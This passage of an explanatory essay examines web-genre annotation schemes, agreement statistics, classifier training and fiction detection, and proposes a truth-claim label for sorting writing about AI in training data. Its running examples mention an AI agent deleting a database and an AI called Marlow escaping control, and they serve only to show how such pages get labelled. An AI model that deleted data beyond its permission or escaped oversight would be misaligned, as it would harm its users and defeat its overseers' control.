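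This becomes a serious problem in X-GENRE, a nine-class scheme that draws on three earlier collections, including CORE. To compare the two schemes, Henriksson and colleagues followed a mapping by X-GENRE's makers, which puts unspecified Narrative pages in the class Prose/Lyrical. They object that such pages resemble informational description more than literature. Under this mapping, a history of early chess computers could end up in the same class as a story about robots.

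The mapping also turns Narrative blog into Opinion/Argumentation. Henriksson and colleagues object to this too, arguing that narratives don't usually express opinions. The choice has a precedent in GINCO, a Slovenian collection that also went into X-GENRE. *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification* (Kuzman, Rupnik and Ljubešić, 2022) defines Opinion/Argumentation as subjective text in which authors give their opinion or narrate their experience. Under that definition, a programmer's blog post about the day an AI agent deleted a database counts as opinion, so someone collecting incident reports would miss it if they kept only news.

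GINCO has a class for Prose, which it defines as literary running text in paragraphs. When its makers reduced their categories to 12, they moved Prose into Other because there was so little of it. Fiction is rare in random samples of the web, so its label is among the first that researchers remove when they shorten a list.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, a scheme that gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The format Creative Writing covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, and makes up 1.9% of the paper's corpus. News Article covers journalists' reports on current events, while Nonfiction Writing includes editorials, essays, memoirs and obituaries. Because topic is a separate label, a user can select creative writing about technology.

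Each page gets only one format, however, so a serial story that several people write on a forum has to be either Creative Writing or Comment Section. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label pages, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. They merged forums with comment sections after finding that models were unsure which to choose. When they changed the order of the options and examples in the prompt, the model gave the same format on 97% of the pages where it had been confident. This test measures the model's consistency, but not whether it identifies fiction correctly.

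*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) labels 23.6 billion documents using two lists of document types. One copies WebOrganizer's formats. The other has a class for literary and creative texts but puts both newspaper reports and opinion columns under News / Editorial, so the Marlow report and the Marlow column would get the same label.

The table shows where the five Marlow passages would probably go, judging by the definitions.

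| Passage | Full CORE | 25-class CORE | X-GENRE | WebOrganizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-fiction scene | Narrative: Short story | Narrative only | Prose/Lyrical | Creative Writing |
| Thought experiment | Opinion: Opinion blog, or Informational Persuasion: Persuasive article | Opinion: Opinion blog, or Informational Persuasion only | Opinion/Argumentation | Nonfiction Writing or Personal Blog |
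| Scenario | Narrative, perhaps Short story | Narrative only | Prose/Lyrical | Creative Writing or Nonfiction Writing |
| News report | Narrative: News report | Narrative: News report | News | News Article |
| Opinion column in a newspaper | Informational Persuasion: Editorial | Informational Persuasion: News and opinion blog or editorial | Opinion/Argumentation | Nonfiction Writing |
| The same column on a blog | Opinion: Opinion blog | Opinion: Opinion blog | Opinion/Argumentation | Personal Blog |

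The last two rows contain the same words. CORE separates them because its tree distinguishes expressing an opinion from using facts to persuade, though a good column does both. Editorial falls under the second, and only eight pages in the whole corpus have a majority for it. In FinCORE, the Finnish counterpart of CORE, Skantsi and Laippala (2023), in *Analyzing the unrestricted web*, decide partly by publisher. A column in a professionally edited newspaper is an editorial, and one on a political party's website is an opinion blog. They report that the line is still blurry. It makes sense to merge the two classes before training a classifier that has to separate argument from reporting.

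None of the schemes has a class for thought experiments or scenarios. A thought experiment usually sits inside an essay, so it takes the essay's label, which leaves out only the fact that its events are suppositions. Scenarios are harder to label. FinCORE defines the purpose of Narrative as telling about events that have already happened, and it puts all fictional texts under Story. GINCO's news class includes events in the near future, which covers a summit next week but hardly an AI escape in 2029. An annotator with a dated account of events that have not happened, and no class for forecasts, will be tempted to call it a story, even though its author offered it as a forecast.

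### How often people agree

A label is useful for training only if a second person would also have chosen it. The 69% agreement usually reported for CORE's main registers combines the 36.9% of pages on which all four coders agreed with the 32.3% on which exactly three did. Other projects use two annotators and report how often they match, so their figures are not directly comparable with CORE's.

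The vote counts allow a conversion. Four coders form six pairs. If all four agree, so do all six pairs. A vote of three to one leaves three agreeing pairs, an even split leaves two, and a vote of two, one and one leaves one. Weighting each pattern by its share of pages gives

0.369 × 1 + 0.323 × 3/6 + 0.117 × 2/6 + 0.175 × 1/6 ≈ 0.60

So two CORE coders picked the same main register about 60% of the time. The same sum for subregisters gives 45%.

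Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Biber and colleagues report 0.47 for main registers, which implies that chance alone would produce about 24% agreement. The GINCO paper uses Krippendorff's alpha, which works on the same principle.

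| Corpus and labels | Annotators | Two annotators agree | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, main registers | Crowd workers | 60% | 0.47 |
| CORE, subregisters | Crowd workers | 45% | 0.40 |
| FinCORE, main registers | Trained annotators | 83% | Not reported |
| FinCORE, full scheme | Trained annotators | 80% | Not reported |
| GINCO, 24 categories | Two doctoral students | 73% | 0.71 |

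Kuzman and colleagues attribute CORE's low agreement to its many fine classes, and they used fewer for GINCO. FinCORE suggests that the annotators matter more than the number of classes. It kept nearly all of CORE's scheme, with 30 subregisters, and its annotators still agreed on about 80% of texts before any discussion. They had backgrounds in linguistics and settled difficult cases as a group. They worked on each text in pairs until agreement was good enough for one person to continue alone.

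Both newer corpora had some advantages in the comparison. Henriksson and colleagues describe the Finnish figure as an F1 score, which would give partial credit when two annotators agree on one of two labels. GINCO's makers first set aside 123 unsuitable texts and split pages that contained separate texts, such as an article followed by its comments. One of their two annotators had also designed the scheme.

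The figures for CORE are also inconsistent. Kuzman and colleagues cite alphas of 0.66 for its main registers and 0.53 for its subregisters, from a study by the linguist Serge Sharoff. Alpha and kappa are almost equal on a corpus this large, and the vote counts fit the lower figures, so GINCO's lead over CORE is probably bigger than its makers claim.

Agreement also varied widely between classes, which averages don't show. Kappa was 0.86 for Interactive Discussion and 0.82 for Lyrical, since a forum thread or a song is easy to recognise. It was 0.51 for Narrative, 0.37 for Informational Description, 0.36 for Opinion and 0.26 for Informational Persuasion. Most serious writing about AI falls into these last four classes.

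### Hybrid documents or poor annotation

When two coders choose Narrative and two choose Opinion, the page may do both, or some of the coders may have made a mistake. Laippala and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that unreliable annotation explains the frequent splits. Their main evidence is that only a handful of the 28 possible pairs of the eight main registers are common. Narrative with Informational Description accounts for 1,786 of the 5,682 even splits, and Narrative with Opinion for 1,623. They also cite linguistic studies in which hybrid pages mixed the features of several registers.

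Many individual pages fit more than one class. Biber and colleagues give the example of a newspaper travel piece that recounts a two-day bicycle ride across northern England and also describes the route for people who might try it. A single label would miss either the story or the description.

The pattern could partly reflect the size of the registers, though, since careless voting would also often pair Narrative, Informational Description and Opinion, the three largest. Size can't fully explain it, because Interactive Discussion has almost three times as many pages as How-to, yet coders split evenly between Informational Description and How-to on 351 pages, and between Interactive Discussion and any other register on at most 41 pages in total. Coders confuse registers that resemble each other, but the resemblance may arise because pages combine the registers or because nobody has explained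 the difference well, and either would produce a pattern.

Informational Persuasion seems to have been poorly explained to the coders. It was chosen by just one of the four coders on 4,506 pages and by all four on only 216. Coders split evenly between it and Informational Description on another 427 pages, which may have more to do with how the class was explained than with the pages themselves.

Subregisters give even less support to the hybrid view. Coders split evenly between 269 different pairs of subregisters, and more than half of the pages with such splits fall outside the seven most common pairs. Biber and colleagues themselves say that these combinations are mostly unsystematic, but the two-vote rule still turns them into double labels.

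Some annotators could assign two labels and did so deliberately, so hybrids are not an artefact of counting votes. In FinCORE, where one person decides whether a text is a hybrid, 810 texts (7.5%) are hybrids. GINCO's annotators gave a second label to 18.7% of texts. Both figures are well below the 29.2% of CORE pages on which votes split, evenly or unevenly. The corpora differ in language and rules, so the gap doesn't measure error exactly, but some of CORE's splits surely reflect disagreement between annotators rather than hybrid texts.

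Kuzman and colleagues looked into why their two annotators did not even partly agree on 8% of texts. In 47% of those cases, the text had features of many genres or of none, and in 32%, the guidelines didn't yet properly cover that kind of text. Better guidelines could resolve the disagreements over poorly covered texts, but would do little for texts with features of many genres or none.

Henriksson and colleagues distinguish hybrid texts that keep their registers in separate parts, such as a personal story followed by a recipe, from those that mix them throughout. An essay on AI risk that opens with a fictional scene and then argues from it has separate parts, so an engineer could cut it in two before labelling. The Marlow column mixes reporting and argument within a few sentences, so it needs both labels.

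If two coders label a page about an AI escape News report and two label it Short story, somebody has misread the page or it doesn't give enough information to tell whether the escape is presented as fact or invention. This differs from a split over whether a page narrates or argues, since a page can easily do both. CORE's rule would still assign both News report and Short story, making the page look like a hybrid. At the level of main registers, the page would count as perfect agreement because all four coders would have chosen Narrative.

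### Graded scores instead of classes

In Sharoff's alternative, Functional Text Dimensions, annotators judge how closely a text resembles each of a set of prototypes, such as an argumentative text or a piece of hard news, instead of choosing between classes. The original version has 18 dimensions. If the scale ran from 0 to 1, the Marlow column might score 0.9 for argument and 0.5 for hard news, and the Marlow report 0 and 1. A hybrid needs no special treatment because it is just a text with more than one high score.

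A graded score from each annotator can separate mixed pages from pages the annotators disagree about. If all four score a page 0.5 for narrative, they agree that it is mixed, and if two score it 0 and two score it 1, they disagree. Converting CORE's votes into scores would not separate these cases, because two votes out of four would count as 0.5 whether the page is half narrative or is entirely narrative and two coders misunderstood the question.

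The drawback of scores is that annotators have to agree on degree as well as kind. Sharoff's first study reached an alpha above 0.76, but Kuzman and colleagues report that a later project got only 0.497 with nine of the 18 dimensions. They attribute inconsistency partly to instructions that ask for a general impression of the text, and they gave their own annotators a list of concrete features to look for. An engineer who wants to remove or tag documents also has to choose a cut-off eventually, which turns the scores back into classes.

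Graded scores work better for a text's purpose than for its truth claims. Annotators can sensibly score an opinion column as mostly argument with some reporting. But a score of 0.5 for "these events are invented" could mean that the text is a true story with invented dialogue, that it is a forecast, or that the annotator couldn't tell, and those cases need different handling.

### A scheme with two labels for each page

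The simplest remedy is to record genre and truth claim in separate fields. There is good precedent for this. WebOrganizer records topic and format separately, and Essential-Web gives each document 12 fields, including one for technical correctness, but neither has a field for truth claims.

The genre field could reuse the 25 classes of simplified CORE, put fiction back as a class called Story, as in FinCORE, and merge editorials with opinion blogs into a class called Opinion piece. Annotators may choose up to two genres for a page. A page that fits no narrower class gets only a main register.

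The truth-claim field has a single question: what does the text ask its reader to accept about its main events? The annotator chooses one of these answers:

- **Happened.** The text presents the events as fact.
- **May happen.** The text presents them as a possible or likely future.
- **Supposed.** The text asks the reader to assume them for the sake of an argument.
- **Invented.** The text presents them as fiction.
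- **No events.** The text recounts nothing in particular, as in a product manual.
- **Cannot tell.** The text does not give enough to decide.

Applied to the five passages, the scheme gives these results.

| Passage | Genre | Truth claim | What decides the truth claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-fiction scene | Story | Invented | The narrator reports Marlow's thoughts |
| Thought experiment | Opinion piece | Supposed | The essay opens with "Suppose" |
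| Scenario | Narrative | May happen | The events are later than the date of the page |
| News report | News report | Happened | The reporter attributes the events to the company |
| Opinion column | Opinion piece and Narrative | Happened | The columnist treats the escape as settled and argues about what to do |

An engineer collecting incident reports can now select every page marked Happened and get the news report, the column and the programmer's blog post about the deleted database, whatever their genres. An engineer who wants to keep fiction out of the final stage of training can remove the pages marked Invented and keep the scenario. With CORE's main registers alone, the fan fiction, the scenario and the news report would all have been labeled Narrative.

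The instructions should tell annotators to judge how a page presents its events and not to check the facts. Annotators need the page's date to recognise a forecast, and they should work from the same material that the classifier will receive. Wettig and colleagues found that giving their classifier the web address improved its accuracy slightly, so it may be better to show the address to both the annotators and the classifier.

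If annotators disagree about genre, the page can keep both labels. If they disagree about the truth claim, a third person should read the page, and if the answer is still unclear, it should be labelled "Cannot tell". FinCORE's annotators could flag texts they were unsure about and texts that were not typical of their register, and both flags would be useful here.

Agreement on the truth claim needs a correction for chance, because one answer may dominate. Suppose 85% of the pages in a sample are marked Happened and 15% are marked Invented. Two people who assigned these answers at random in the same proportions would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of pages. If the real annotators agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. That is below the 0.67 that Kuzman and colleagues give as the lowest acceptable alpha.

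No existing corpus has truth-claim labels, so someone would have to pay for them. CORE paid 44 cents for four votes on each page. At that rate, labeling 5,000 pages about AI would cost $2,200, but CORE's crowd workers agreed on a main register only 60% of the time. Two trained annotators would cost more per vote but would probably be worth it. Many of the pages should come from fiction archives, forecasting sites and essay collections, because a random sample of 5,000 web pages with CORE's proportions would include only about 15 short stories or novels.

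## Training a classifier on the open web

An engineer with a set of labelled pages still has to clean the text, cut it to length, turn the labels into numbers, fine-tune a pretrained model, set a threshold and run the classifier over the crawl. Each step can change the labels a page like the Marlow scene receives. Some choices also raise the test score without improving the labels.

### Cleaning the page and cutting it to length

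Before training, Henriksson and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate, duplicate pages, and text outside the main content from their corpora. Removing duplicates matters for the test because the classifier has already been trained on the correct label for any page that appears in both the training and test data.

Reducing a web page to its main text removes clues to its genre. *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar* (Laippala, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that Asheghi and colleagues ran on a hand-picked collection of 15 web genres. A classifier that used only the characters of the plain text was right about 79% of the time. One that also used words, grammar, text statistics, headers and links reached 90%. Because several things changed at once, the headers and links account for only part of the gain. But it is easy to save the page's title, address and headings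 in a separate field before cleaning, and nobody can recover them from the cleaned text.

XLM-R, the model behind TurkuNLP's classifiers, accepts at most 512 tokens, as does the older BERT. The limit exists because these models compare every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons. In CORE, 512 tokens come to about 330 words. The average news report in the 2021 study has 1,074 words and the average short story 3,178, so a classifier typically receives about a third of a report and a tenth of a story.

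In the paper that released CORE, Laippala and colleagues tested which 512 tokens of a document to keep. They cut each document into 512-token blocks, took blocks from the beginning, the end and points in between, and trained and tested BERT on different combinations. The beginning gave the best results. A model trained on openings lost almost ten percentage points when tested on later blocks, and training on every block was worse than training on openings alone. A second network, trained to combine BERT's predictions for all the blocks of a document, reached an F1 of 66.6%, slightly below BERT's score with the first block.

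One explanation they suggest is that writers make the kind of text clear early on, and that conventions such as the city at the top of a news report also tend to appear near the beginning. They consider another explanation, that CORE's coders judged pages by their openings, but think this is unlikely because an older classifier using whole documents had scored 74.5%.

That isn't a strong argument. The 74.5% comes from pages on which at least three coders had agreed, and those pages are easier to classify. Since most texts stay in one register, a classifier could also do well on whole documents even if the coders had read only the first screen. CORE's coders earned 11 cents a page, so some of them probably skimmed 3,000-word stories. If they did, some labels describe only the opening of a page, and testing against those labels can't show what the classifier missed further down.

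The token limit matters most for pages whose frame changes, such as an essay that begins with a story or a shocking report that is revealed as fiction at the end. These pages are too rare to affect an average score much. Henriksson and colleagues trained BGE-M3 with limits of 512 and 2,048 tokens, and the longer limit raised its English F1 by only one point, from 73% to 74%. A developer who cares about the average could reasonably keep the short limit, but someone sorting stories about AI from arguments about AI should probably use the longer one.

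A precaution that takes less work is to classify the last 512 tokens as well as the first, and set aside any page whose two ends get different labels. Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala (2025), in *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation*, go further and use a classifier to divide web texts into segments by register. Both methods need a classifier trained on some endings, since one trained on openings does worse on later text. People would have to label those endings separately, because the page's label may be wrong for its last paragraphs.

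### Encoding the labels

The model outputs one number per label, so each training page also needs one number per label, which is 1 if the page has that label and 0 if it doesn't. With label propagation, a page marked 1 for a subregister is also marked 1 for its main register.

| Page | Labels set to 1 without propagation | Labels set to 1 with propagation |
|---|---|---|
| News report | News report | Narrative, News report |
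| Opinion blog | Opinion blog | Opinion, Opinion blog |
| Narrative that fits no subregister | Narrative | Narrative |

Without propagation, the label Narrative in effect means "a narrative that isn't a news report, a sports report or any other named kind". The model has to learn that a news report is a counterexample to Narrative, even though it narrates events. Propagation makes every news report an example of Narrative instead.

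When Laippala and colleagues introduced propagation, the F1 of their largest BERT model on CORE rose from 58% to 68%. Most of the gain came from recall, which rose from 51% to 65%, while precision rose from 68% to 71%. They also tried treating every combination of labels as its own class, which produced 460 classes and an F1 of 56%.

They attribute the gain from propagation partly to the extra training examples for main registers and partly to the structure it makes explicit. Both explanations are plausible, but propagation also adds labels to the test pages, which can raise the score without any improvement in the classifier. Suppose a classifier mistakes a news report for a sports report. Without propagation, it has one wrong label and one missing label, for an F1 of 0 on that page. With propagation, it also gets Narrative right, since that is the main register of both, so it has one correct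 label, one wrong and one missing. Its F1 is now 0.5, although it made the same mistake. To find out how much of the ten-point gain is real, a researcher would have to score both versions on the subregisters alone.

Propagation is still worth using because a page that doesn't clearly fit any subregister can at least receive a main register. Henriksson and colleagues found that their models rarely contradicted the hierarchy, for example by assigning News report without Narrative. They also tried separate labels such as "Other Narrative" for pages with no subregister, but dropped them because the results were much worse.

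The truth-claim field proposed in the previous section needs a different encoding. A page can be both Narrative and Opinion, but its main events can't be both Happened and Invented. For a field with only one right answer, the usual choice is the softmax function, which turns the model's numbers *z* into scores that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here pₖ is the score for answer *k*, and the sum runs over all the answers. Raising the score for Invented lowers the others. One model could produce both fields, with independent scores for genre and softmax scores for the truth claim.

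### Fine-tuning the model

XLM-R is an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers describing it instead of writing more text. Fine-tuning adds a final layer with one output per label and then adjusts the whole model on the labelled pages. For each label, the training program computes a penalty called binary cross-entropy:

penalty = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In this formula, *y* is the human label, 1 or 0, and *p* is the model's score. If the page is a news report, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, so confident mistakes change the model most.

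Henriksson and colleagues used 70% of their pages for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. They trained in batches of eight pages, going through the training data up to 30 times and stopping early if the loss on the 10% set hadn't improved for five rounds. They trained each model three times from different random starting points, and the English F1 scores for the full set of labels usually varied by less than half a point.

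A classifier doesn't need a huge number of training pages. On the Finnish corpus, F1 was already high after about 1,000 training documents. For English, according to the same paper, learning slows after 5,000 documents and stops after 10,000. The 5,000 pages about AI suggested in the previous section should therefore be enough for the common classes.

Rare classes are harder for a classifier to learn. The team tried penalizing mistakes on them more heavily, then focusing training on difficult pages, but neither helped. The remaining option is to find more examples of the rare class, which for fiction means going to the archives where people post it.

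Adding training data in other languages does not make up for poor English labels. The team's 72,504 documents cover 16 languages, but they trained on only five: English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. Training on all five together raised F1 by three points each for French and Turkish but lowered it from 74% to 72% for English. They attribute the English drop to CORE's crowd workers, who applied the scheme differently from the trained annotators used elsewhere. The model also works on languages missing from its fine-tuning data, though unevenly. Its F1 was 82% on Urdu and 51% on Japanese, but those test sets had only 160 and 100 pages, respectively.

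### Setting the threshold

Take an invented essay of 1,500 words that opens with the Marlow scene, stretched to 250 words. The writer then breaks off with "None of this has happened" and spends the rest of the essay arguing for stricter rules on AI. The first 512 tokens contain the whole scene and about 80 words of argument. Suppose the classifier returns these scores:

| Label | Score | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.5 |
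|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 0.81 | Assigned | Assigned |
| Opinion | 0.46 | Assigned | Not assigned |
| Opinion blog | 0.42 | Assigned | Not assigned |
| News report | 0.12 | Not assigned | Not assigned |

At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier correctly labels the essay a hybrid document. At 0.5, it labels the essay Narrative with no subregister, the same label a short story would get, because simplified CORE has no class for fiction. An engineer who removed pages with that label to get rid of fiction would lose the essay at 0.5 but keep it at 0.4.

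If the scene were 400 words long, the classifier would receive only narrative. The opinion label might then score 0.07, too low to pass any sensible threshold.

Henriksson and colleagues used one threshold for all labels and chose it by micro F1, so the choice depends mostly on common classes such as news. Someone who cares about stories or opinion pieces should set a separate threshold for each of those labels.

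The pages used to set the threshold should contain each genre in roughly the same proportion as the crawl. If half the training pages come from fiction archives, the model will overestimate how common fiction is and score too many pages as fiction. Choosing the threshold on the same mixture would hide this error.

### Scores for stories, news and opinion

The most useful figures for individual classes come from the 2021 study, which used a linear support vector machine. This older kind of classifier adds up weighted counts of words and grammatical tags, in this case from the whole document. Laippala and colleagues kept only the 25,176 pages where at least three of CORE's four coders had agreed on the subregister, then trained and tested the classifier 100 times on different random divisions of those pages.

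| Subregister | Pages | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| News report or news blog | 7,967 | 85% or more |
| Short story | 183 | Nearly 80% |
| Opinion blog | 2,064 | 50% or less |

The classifier identifies fiction surprisingly well for such a small class. Opinion blogs have 11 times as many examples and score far worse, so a shortage of training data can't be the main problem. The researchers point to earlier linguistic work showing that the language of opinion blogs varies a lot.

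The classifier also relied on different evidence for stories and for news. Adding grammatical tags to the words raised the F1 for short stories by at least ten points but made little difference for news reports. Some of the words that counted towards news were topic words, such as "uk", which was among the 50 strongest features in 84 of the 100 runs, and "argentina", which was among them in 78. A report about an AI system and its server logs would contain few such words, but it would still have the reporting verbs and past tenses that the classifier also used.

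BERT's scores on the full corpus followed a similar order. Laippala and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier does across all thresholds. BERT scored 90% or more on news reports. Its curve for short stories was weaker, but it could still identify most of them.

The F1 of nearly 80% for stories would fall on a crawl, where stories are rarer. If precision and recall were both 0.80 on the 183 stories, the classifier would find about 146 of them and wrongly label about 37 of the other 24,993 pages, or 0.15%, as stories. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on a million web pages, of which 3,000 (0.3%) were stories, it would find 2,400 stories and wrongly label about 1,460 other pages. Precision would fall to 0.62, so more than a third of the pages labeled as stories would be something else. Actual precision would probably be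 even lower, because the 2021 study left out the pages that people found hard.

### The ceiling near 80%

Henriksson and colleagues compared XLM-R Large, which has 561 million parameters, with a 3.5-billion-parameter version, two models with additional pretraining, and one with a longer input. Trained on all five languages, every model reached an average F1 of 76% or 77%. Switching from 25 classes to X-GENRE's nine made no difference. Their best result, 79%, came from training only on pages with a single register and testing on all pages, including hybrids. They conclude that performance on these corpora has a ceiling of around 80%, which they attribute to ambiguity in web registers rather than weakness in the models.

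To test this, the team looked for pages with doubtful labels. They divided the corpus into five parts, trained a classifier on four, predicted the labels of the fifth, and repeated this until every page had a prediction. A program called Cleanlab then flagged the 24% of pages where the prediction and the human label strongly disagreed. The team trained one model on all the pages and another on only the 76% that were not flagged.

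| Training pages | F1 on unflagged pages | F1 on flagged pages | F1 on all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 42% | 77% |
| Unflagged only | 91% | 39% | 59% |

The 91% is an average over five languages. For English it was 85%.

The jump to 91% is much weaker evidence than it looks. Even if every label were correct and every page clear, and the classifier simply got a fifth of them wrong, removing the pages where it disagreed with the labels would raise its score in the same way. The experiment confirms that the flagged pages are the ones the classifier gets wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the page, the annotator or the model is at fault.

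The 59% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Micro F1 on all pages must be a weighted average of the F1 on the flagged and unflagged pages, with weights that depend on how many labels each group has. With the shares of pages as approximate weights, the first row gives 0.76 × 89 + 0.24 × 42, or about 78%, close to the reported 77%. The second gives 0.76 × 91 + 0.24 × 39, or about 79%, 20 points above the reported figure. For 59% to be right, the flagged quarter of the pages would need to hold around 60% of the labels. The team concludes from the 59% that difficult pages are valuable in training. That may well be true, but the figure is too doubtful to support it unless the test sets differed in some other way.

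A comparison with human annotators is stronger evidence. For three of the languages, researchers measured how often two trained annotators chose the same labels. The table shows those figures alongside the F1 of XLM-R Large, trained on all five languages. The Finnish row covers main registers and subregisters together, while the other two cover only main registers.

| Language | Two annotators agree | Classifier's F1 |
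|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 80% | 79% |
| French | 78% | 78% |
| Swedish | 84% | 82% |

The classifier matches an annotator's labels about as often as a second annotator would. The French and Swedish agreement figures come from earlier, smaller versions of the corpora, and agreement isn't quite the same measure as F1, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, it suggests that a better classifier could score only slightly higher on these labels.

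Some of the disagreement comes from poor annotation rather than from ambiguity in the pages themselves. English, which relied on crowd workers, has the lowest F1 for main registers of the five languages. Better annotation might raise the ceiling, and so might better models. The models that tied at 76% or 77% are closely related, since two of them started out as XLM-R and the largest is a bigger version of it. Their similar scores are therefore little evidence of how a different kind of model would perform.

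Cleanlab finds hard pages by comparing a prediction with a human label, so someone labelling a crawl can't use it to remove them, because pages in a crawl have no human labels. An engineer could set aside pages with middling scores instead, but would still have to decide whether to train on them. Most of the pages Cleanlab flagged had a main register and no subregister, as short stories do in simplified CORE. It also removed most of the class that combines editorials with news and opinion blogs, which is where simplified CORE puts newspaper columns. The score of 91% was therefore measured on pages from which many of the stories and columns had probably been removed.

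### Running the classifier over a crawl

Engineers still use small encoders at this stage, even though far more capable language models are available, because small encoders are faster. A classifier that handled 1,000 pages a second would need 11.6 days for a billion pages, and one 20 times slower would need almost eight months.

Henriksson and colleagues also fine-tuned one text-generating model, Mixtral 8x7B. It uses 13 billion parameters at each step, about 23 times as many as XLM-R Large has in total, yet its average F1 was three points lower, at 74%. The team had compressed it to save memory, which may explain part of the gap. The result is a reason not to assume that a larger model will classify genres better, but it is weak evidence of what today's best models could do. Mixtral is old, and fine-tuning it is very different from giving a current model the class definitions and asking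 it to choose.

The HPLT team used an encoder-based classifier, which gave almost a quarter of the English documents more than one label. This is close to 25%, the upper estimate that Henriksson and colleagues cite for hybrids on the web, but a similar total doesn't show that the classifier picked the right pages. The team found that telling hybrids from other pages was harder than labelling the hybrids. The published scores are therefore a better basis than the labels for using HPLT to study writing about AI.

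Wettig and colleagues combined the two kinds of model for WebOrganizer by training a small classifier on a very large model's labels. The large model runs only on a sample of pages, and if the list of classes changes, they can rerun it instead of hiring annotators. An engineer could add truth-claim labels to a crawl in the same way.

The small classifier also learns the large model's mistakes. If the large model labels every forecast scenario Creative Writing, the small one will probably do the same, and a test against the large model's labels will count those answers as correct. Only a test set labelled by people can expose the error, so some of the money saved on annotators should be spent on one.

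## Telling fiction from true stories

Even a perfect Narrative label would group memoirs, news features and short stories together, because they all tell of events that happen to somebody. Researchers who build story detectors often want this grouping. In *NarraDetect*, Piper and Bagga (2025) collected 13,543 five-sentence passages from 18 genres. They put fictional and true stories in the narrative class, and court decisions, book reviews and legal contracts in the other.

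Antoniak, Mire and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?*, looked for stories in 502 Reddit posts and comments. They counted as a story any sequence of connected events involving one or more people, even a single sentence inside a request for advice, and they allowed some hypothetical stories. Their best classifier reached an F1 of 0.86. It should correctly flag both the Marlow scene and the Marlow news report as stories.

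Measuring how narrative a text is doesn't separate fiction from fact either. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million short passages on 12 features, such as conflict, sensory detail and how much the events are seen from one character's perspective. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, had similar profiles, with high scores for perspective and conflict and lower scores for placing the reader in a particular time. Presumably many of the Gutenberg passages come from novels and many of the Reddit ones from people describing their own lives.

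### The signs of invented narration

In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, Piper and Zhou (2024) tried to determine whether a text tells an imaginary story or a true one. Their software sorted words into 40 broad categories of meaning, so that "eyes", "head" and "hand" all counted as body nouns. They divided each category's count by the document's length and gave the results to a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. Using categories instead of words keeps the classifier from learning the names of famous characters.

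The strongest signs of fiction in novels and fan fiction were verbs of perception, movement and physical contact, and nouns for body parts. Literary scholars would add dialogue and access to a character's thoughts. All of these signs depend on what the writer can know.

| Sign | Example | Why it suggests invention |
|---|---|---|
| Perception verbs | "Dana saw the light change" | A reporter rarely knows what each person noticed |
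| Body nouns | "Her hands shook" | Witnesses seldom record small gestures |
| Physical contact | "He grabbed the cable" | A novelist tells the action move by move, and a reporter usually summarises it |
| Dialogue | A whole argument, word for word | A reporter needs a recording or a good witness |
| Another mind's thoughts | "Not yet, it thought" | A reporter knows only what people say they thought |

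None of these signs is proof. A memoirist remembers her own hands shaking, and a magazine writer can rebuild a scene from long interviews.

Verbs of speaking and thinking are not among the five strongest categories in any of Piper and Zhou's comparisons. This makes sense, since news reports are full of "said" and memoirists often write "I knew". Johnson and colleagues found that personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on a character's perspective, as creative writing did. "Not yet, it thought" is a good clue that a text is fiction because the thought belongs to someone other than the narrator, but a count of thinking verbs doesn't record whose thought it is. A model that processes words in context, such as XLM-R, could at least learn to distinguish a narrator's thoughts from someone else's.

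Stories about AI may also lack the bodily signs. Marlow has no eyes or hands to describe. The scene includes "felt", "thought" and a woman reaching a server room, but it never mentions a body part or touch. A classifier that relies on these signs could do well on most fiction and still miss stories told from an AI's point of view, which are the ones that someone worried about a model's dispositions would most want to find.

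### Why the published scores are so high

Piper and Zhou's scores are close to perfect, but most of their test sets contained far more fiction than non-fiction. A program that called every text fiction would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to fiction's share of the texts. The last column of the table gives that program's F1 score, assuming the published scores are for the fiction class.

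| Comparison | Fiction texts | Other texts | F1 | F1 if everything is called fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary fiction and non-fiction books | 1,934 | 627 | 0.973 | 0.86 |
| First-person fiction and memoir | 1,025 | 229 | 0.964 | 0.90 |
| Third-person fiction and biography | 900 | 193 | 0.987 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction and Reddit stories | 9,948 | 2,643 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Pages from HathiTrust, a digital library of scanned books | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.886 | 0.67 |

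The comparison with memoir is the most useful here because both sides tell of a life in the first person. The classifier did clearly better than the trivial program, but it was given whole books, and a slight preference for body nouns is easy to measure over tens of thousands of words. The score is lower on the HathiTrust texts, which are single pages.

Piper and Zhou also trained BERT on very short passages from the contemporary books, half of them fiction. It reached an F1 of 0.80 with one sentence and 0.90 with five. An older experiment, *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* (Stevanak, Larue and Carr, 2018), ignored what words mean and used only which words occur within four places of each other. It correctly sorted about 74% of novels and 69% of news stories, and needed passages of a similar length, at least 100 to 200 words.

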